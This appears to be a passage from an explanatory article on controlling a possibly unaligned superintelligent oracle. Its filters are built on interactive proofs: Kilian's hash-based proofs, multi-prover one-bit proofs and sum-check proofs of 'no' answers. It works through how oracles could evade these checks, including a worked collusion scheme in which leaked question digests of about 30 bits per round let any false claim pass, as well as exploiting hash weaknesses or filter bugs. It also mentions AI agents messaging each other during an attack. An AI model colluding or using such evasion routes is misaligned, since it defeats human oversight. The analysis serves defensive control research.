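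Goldreich and colleagues give strong evidence that a single oracle can't prove NP-complete claims with O(log n) bits in a fixed number of rounds, even if the coins are secret. They show that whenever a claim has such a short proof, its opposite also has an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, though the oracle may have to send many more bits. If NP-complete claims had such short proofs, an oracle could prove in a few rounds that no proof of the Riemann hypothesis below a given length exists. The polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of increasingly hard problem classes built on NP, would also collapse to a finite number of levels, but most researchers believe that it never ends.

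This restricts only the messages the oracle sends to the filter, so the oracle can still submit a long written proof for a one-bit verdict. A questioner who wants both a simple filter and an answer to an NP-complete problem needs another method.

In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way for a prover to convince a verifier using few bits, assuming the prover's computing power is limited. The prover writes out a long proof in a form that the verifier can check by reading a few random places. The prover then uses a hash function to make a short fingerprint of the whole proof, and sends it to the verifier. The verifier picks the places, and the prover reveals them along with evidence that they match the fingerprint. The total number of bits grows only as a power of the logarithm of the length of the question.

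A prover could cheat by finding two texts with the same fingerprint, which Kilian assumed takes more computing power than any prover has. Goldreich and Håstad note that proofs relying on this kind of assumption seem far more powerful than proofs that must withstand an unlimited prover. But the questioner would then be relying on a limit to the oracle's abilities. Nobody has proved that secure hash functions exist, and a superintelligent oracle is the opponent most likely to find a weakness in one.

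### Several oracles with one bit each

Another way to get more from short replies is to question several oracles separately. *On the Power of Many One-Bit Provers* (Austrin, Håstad and Pass, 2018) studies proofs in which each of k provers sends one bit. It assumes that completeness is close to 1 and that the verifier chooses all its questions before it receives any reply.

Two oracles are enough for NP-complete problems. The proof uses a method, published by Håstad in 2001, that converts any claim in NP into a long list of equations. Each equation has three unknowns, all of them 0 or 1, and specifies whether their sum is odd or even. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies almost all the equations, but if it is false, no assignment satisfies much more than half.

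The two oracles are supposed to agree in advance on an assignment that satisfies almost all the equations. The filter then tests them as follows:

1. It picks an equation at random, such as "x1 + x2 + x4 is odd".
2. It picks a random set of unknowns, such as x2, x3 and x5, and asks the second oracle whether their sum is odd or even.
3. It asks the first oracle the same about the unknowns that appear in either the equation or the random set, but not in both. In this example they are x1, x3, x4 and x5.
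4. It combines the two replies and accepts if the result agrees with the equation.

Together, the two questions include x1, x2 and x4 once each, and x3 and x5 twice. Counting an unknown twice can't change whether a total is odd or even, so honest replies give the correct result for the equation. Suppose the agreed values of x1 to x5 are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The first oracle's sum is 2 and the second's is 1, so their total is odd, as the equation requires.

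Each oracle sees only a random set of unknowns, so neither can tell which equation the filter is testing. Austrin and colleagues prove that the oracles can do no better than to answer honestly from the best single assignment, so the filter accepts a false claim only slightly more than half the time in one round. After 20 rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim falls to about one in a million, and the oracles have sent only 40 bits, however long a written proof would be.

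With three oracles, the filter can test two equations at once, which reduces the soundness error to about 1/4. What three one-bit oracles can prove depends on how much error the filter tolerates in a single round:

| Soundness error | What three oracles can prove | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | Only what the filter could work out alone | BPP |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | The same claims as a single oracle with one bit | SZK |
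| 1/4 to 1/2 | At least every claim that one oracle can prove in a fixed number of rounds with messages of reasonable length, which includes all of NP | At least AM, within EXP |
| Above 1/2 | Claims whose written proofs may be exponentially long | NEXP |

EXP is the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, which may multiply by a fixed factor whenever the question gets slightly longer.

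The limit of 1/8 again comes from guessing, since three random bits match three honest replies one time in eight. If the soundness error is below 1/4, two of the three oracles are almost unnecessary. The filter could question only the first oracle and accept if some pair of replies from the others would have completed a proof. Two oracles answering at random would guess that pair a quarter of the time. So if a lying first oracle could pass this shorter test with probability q, three lying oracles could pass the full test with probability at least q/4. When the full test's soundness error is below 1/4, q must therefore be below 1, and the shorter test is a one-bit proof.

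Austrin and colleagues don't know exactly what three oracles can prove when the error is between 1/4 and 1/2. They think it plausible that a class smaller than EXP is enough for errors just above 1/4, but they have little intuition about which one. The NEXP result also has little practical use for a questioner, because the oracles may need to work out an exponentially long proof before they can answer questions about it.

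All these proofs are sound only if the oracles can't communicate after they receive their questions. Suppose the list in the two-oracle test has a million equations. The oracles agree that the second will always reply "even" and will secretly send the first a 30-bit digest of its question. For each equation, the first oracle works out what the second would have been asked if the filter had picked that equation, and checks whether the digest of that question matches the one it was sent. Almost always, only one equation matches, and the first oracle gives the reply that satisfies it. So about 30 leaked bits per round are enough to make any false claim pass the test. Isolating the oracles may be difficult, as OpenAI agents showed when they exchanged messages during the Hugging Face attack.

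However, these proofs withstand the silent coordination that led Christiano to withdraw his scheme. The bound on soundness error holds for every joint strategy, so it doesn't matter whether the oracles are copies of one program, predict each other perfectly or agreed on a plan in advance. An oracle that can't see the other's question can't tell which equation the filter is testing. Coordinating oracles can make the filter reject a true claim, but without a leak they have only a tiny chance of making it accept a false one.

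### Proving that the answer is "no"

With Christiano's filter, a true "no" looks the same as a refusal. In 2022, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposed using interactive proofs to remove much of this ambiguity. It contrasts an "NP-oracle", which submits written proofs to a checker, with an "IP-oracle", which must pass a filter by answering its questions. In both designs, only the verdict leaves the box.

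The proposal relies on a theorem from around 1990, which Goldreich and colleagues credit to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir. If the oracle may send many bits over many rounds, it can prove the answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A program that determines whether the answer is "yes" also determines whether it is "no", so the oracle can prove either answer.

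The main idea behind the theorem is to turn the claim that there are no solutions into a claim about a sum. Suppose there are two unknowns, each 0 or 1, and a solution requires both to be 1. The product x1·x2 is then 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. Summing this product over all four combinations gives the number of solutions, which is 1. A dishonest oracle claims there are none.

The oracle must send the filter a formula that gives, for any value t of x1, the total over both values of x2. The correct formula is t·0 + t·1 = t. The filter adds the values of the formula it receives at t = 0 and t = 1 and checks that the sum equals the claimed number of solutions. The correct formula gives 0 + 1 = 1, which would expose the oracle's false claim of 0. The oracle therefore has to send a different formula, such as 1 − 2t, which gives 1 + (−1) = 0.

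The filter then picks a random value of t from 0 to 100 and calculates the true total at that point, using remainders after division by 101. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at t = 34, so the filter has a 1 in 101 chance of missing the lie.

With more unknowns, the filter can't calculate the total over the remaining ones, so it fixes x1 at the random value and asks the oracle to justify the new total in the same way, one unknown at a time. A lie about the first total forces the oracle to keep lying, unless it is lucky with one of the random values. When every unknown has a value, the filter can check the final number itself.

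A realistic problem might have 1,000 unknowns, each appearing in up to ten conditions. The straight lines then become curves that can agree in up to ten places, and the filter has to use a prime number at least 1,000 bits long. The oracle's chance of proving a false claim is negligible. It sends the filter about 11 million bits, but the questioner still receives only the verdict.

### What provable "no" answers would change

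An IP-oracle can't misdirect a digit-by-digit search with a false "no", except with negligible probability. If the oracle refuses to answer, the filter reports that it received no proof of either answer, and the questioner can stop.

This greatly reduces the oracles' influence. In a search with 80 questions, coordinating oracles that don't mind punishment can produce up to 2^80 patterns of verdicts. If every answer needs a proof and the search stops at the first one missing, there are only 81 outcomes, or about 6.3 bits of influence, because the search either finishes or stops at one of the 80 questions. If a program runs the whole search and releases only the finished solution or a single failure message, the oracles can decide only whether she gets the solution, which is one bit.

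Interactive proofs stop a refusal from passing for an answer, but they can't force an oracle to cooperate.

According to the proposal, it is unclear how much work the prover must do. The theorem guarantees that an oracle with enough memory can compute its replies, but Goldreich and Håstad's general bound on the time needed is exponential. In the example with 1,000 unknowns, calculating the first formula directly means adding up 2^999 terms. Even if the oracle knows a clever argument for why no solution exists, that argument may not help it compute the exact totals the filter requires at random points. If the argument is short enough to write down, the oracle could submit it to an ordinary proof checker instead. Interactive proofs are therefore most useful when a "no" has no short written proof but the oracle can still calculate the totals, and nobody knows how many important questions are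 like that.

Christiano's search avoids this problem because it needs only the shortest solution that the oracles can find. With an IP-oracle, the search would stop at the first "no" that the oracle couldn't prove, even if the oracle cooperated fully.

The questioner also has to state her question mathematically. According to the proposal, this should work for proving theorems, finding security flaws and designing software or hardware to a specification. Success is much less certain in nanotechnology, where someone would first have to describe mathematically what a device should do. Another limitation acknowledged in the proposal is that an algorithm could meet its specification and still be unsafe, even though the oracle had no say in choosing it.

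Finally, the calculated soundness error applies only if the filter works as intended, and the proposal itself describes its filter as "hopefully bug-free". The filter in the last example is simpler in one respect than a checker for written proofs, because it only does arithmetic with fixed-length numbers. But another program has to translate the question into a formula, and if it makes a mistake, the oracle may give a valid proof of the wrong claim. One-bit replies are the safest input for a filter, since someone could test it on both possible replies to any given question, but they don't protect it against a predictable coin. If a filter has even a 1% chance of containing a bug that the oracle can exploit, adding rounds to reduce a soundness error of one in a million will barely change the questioner's total risk.
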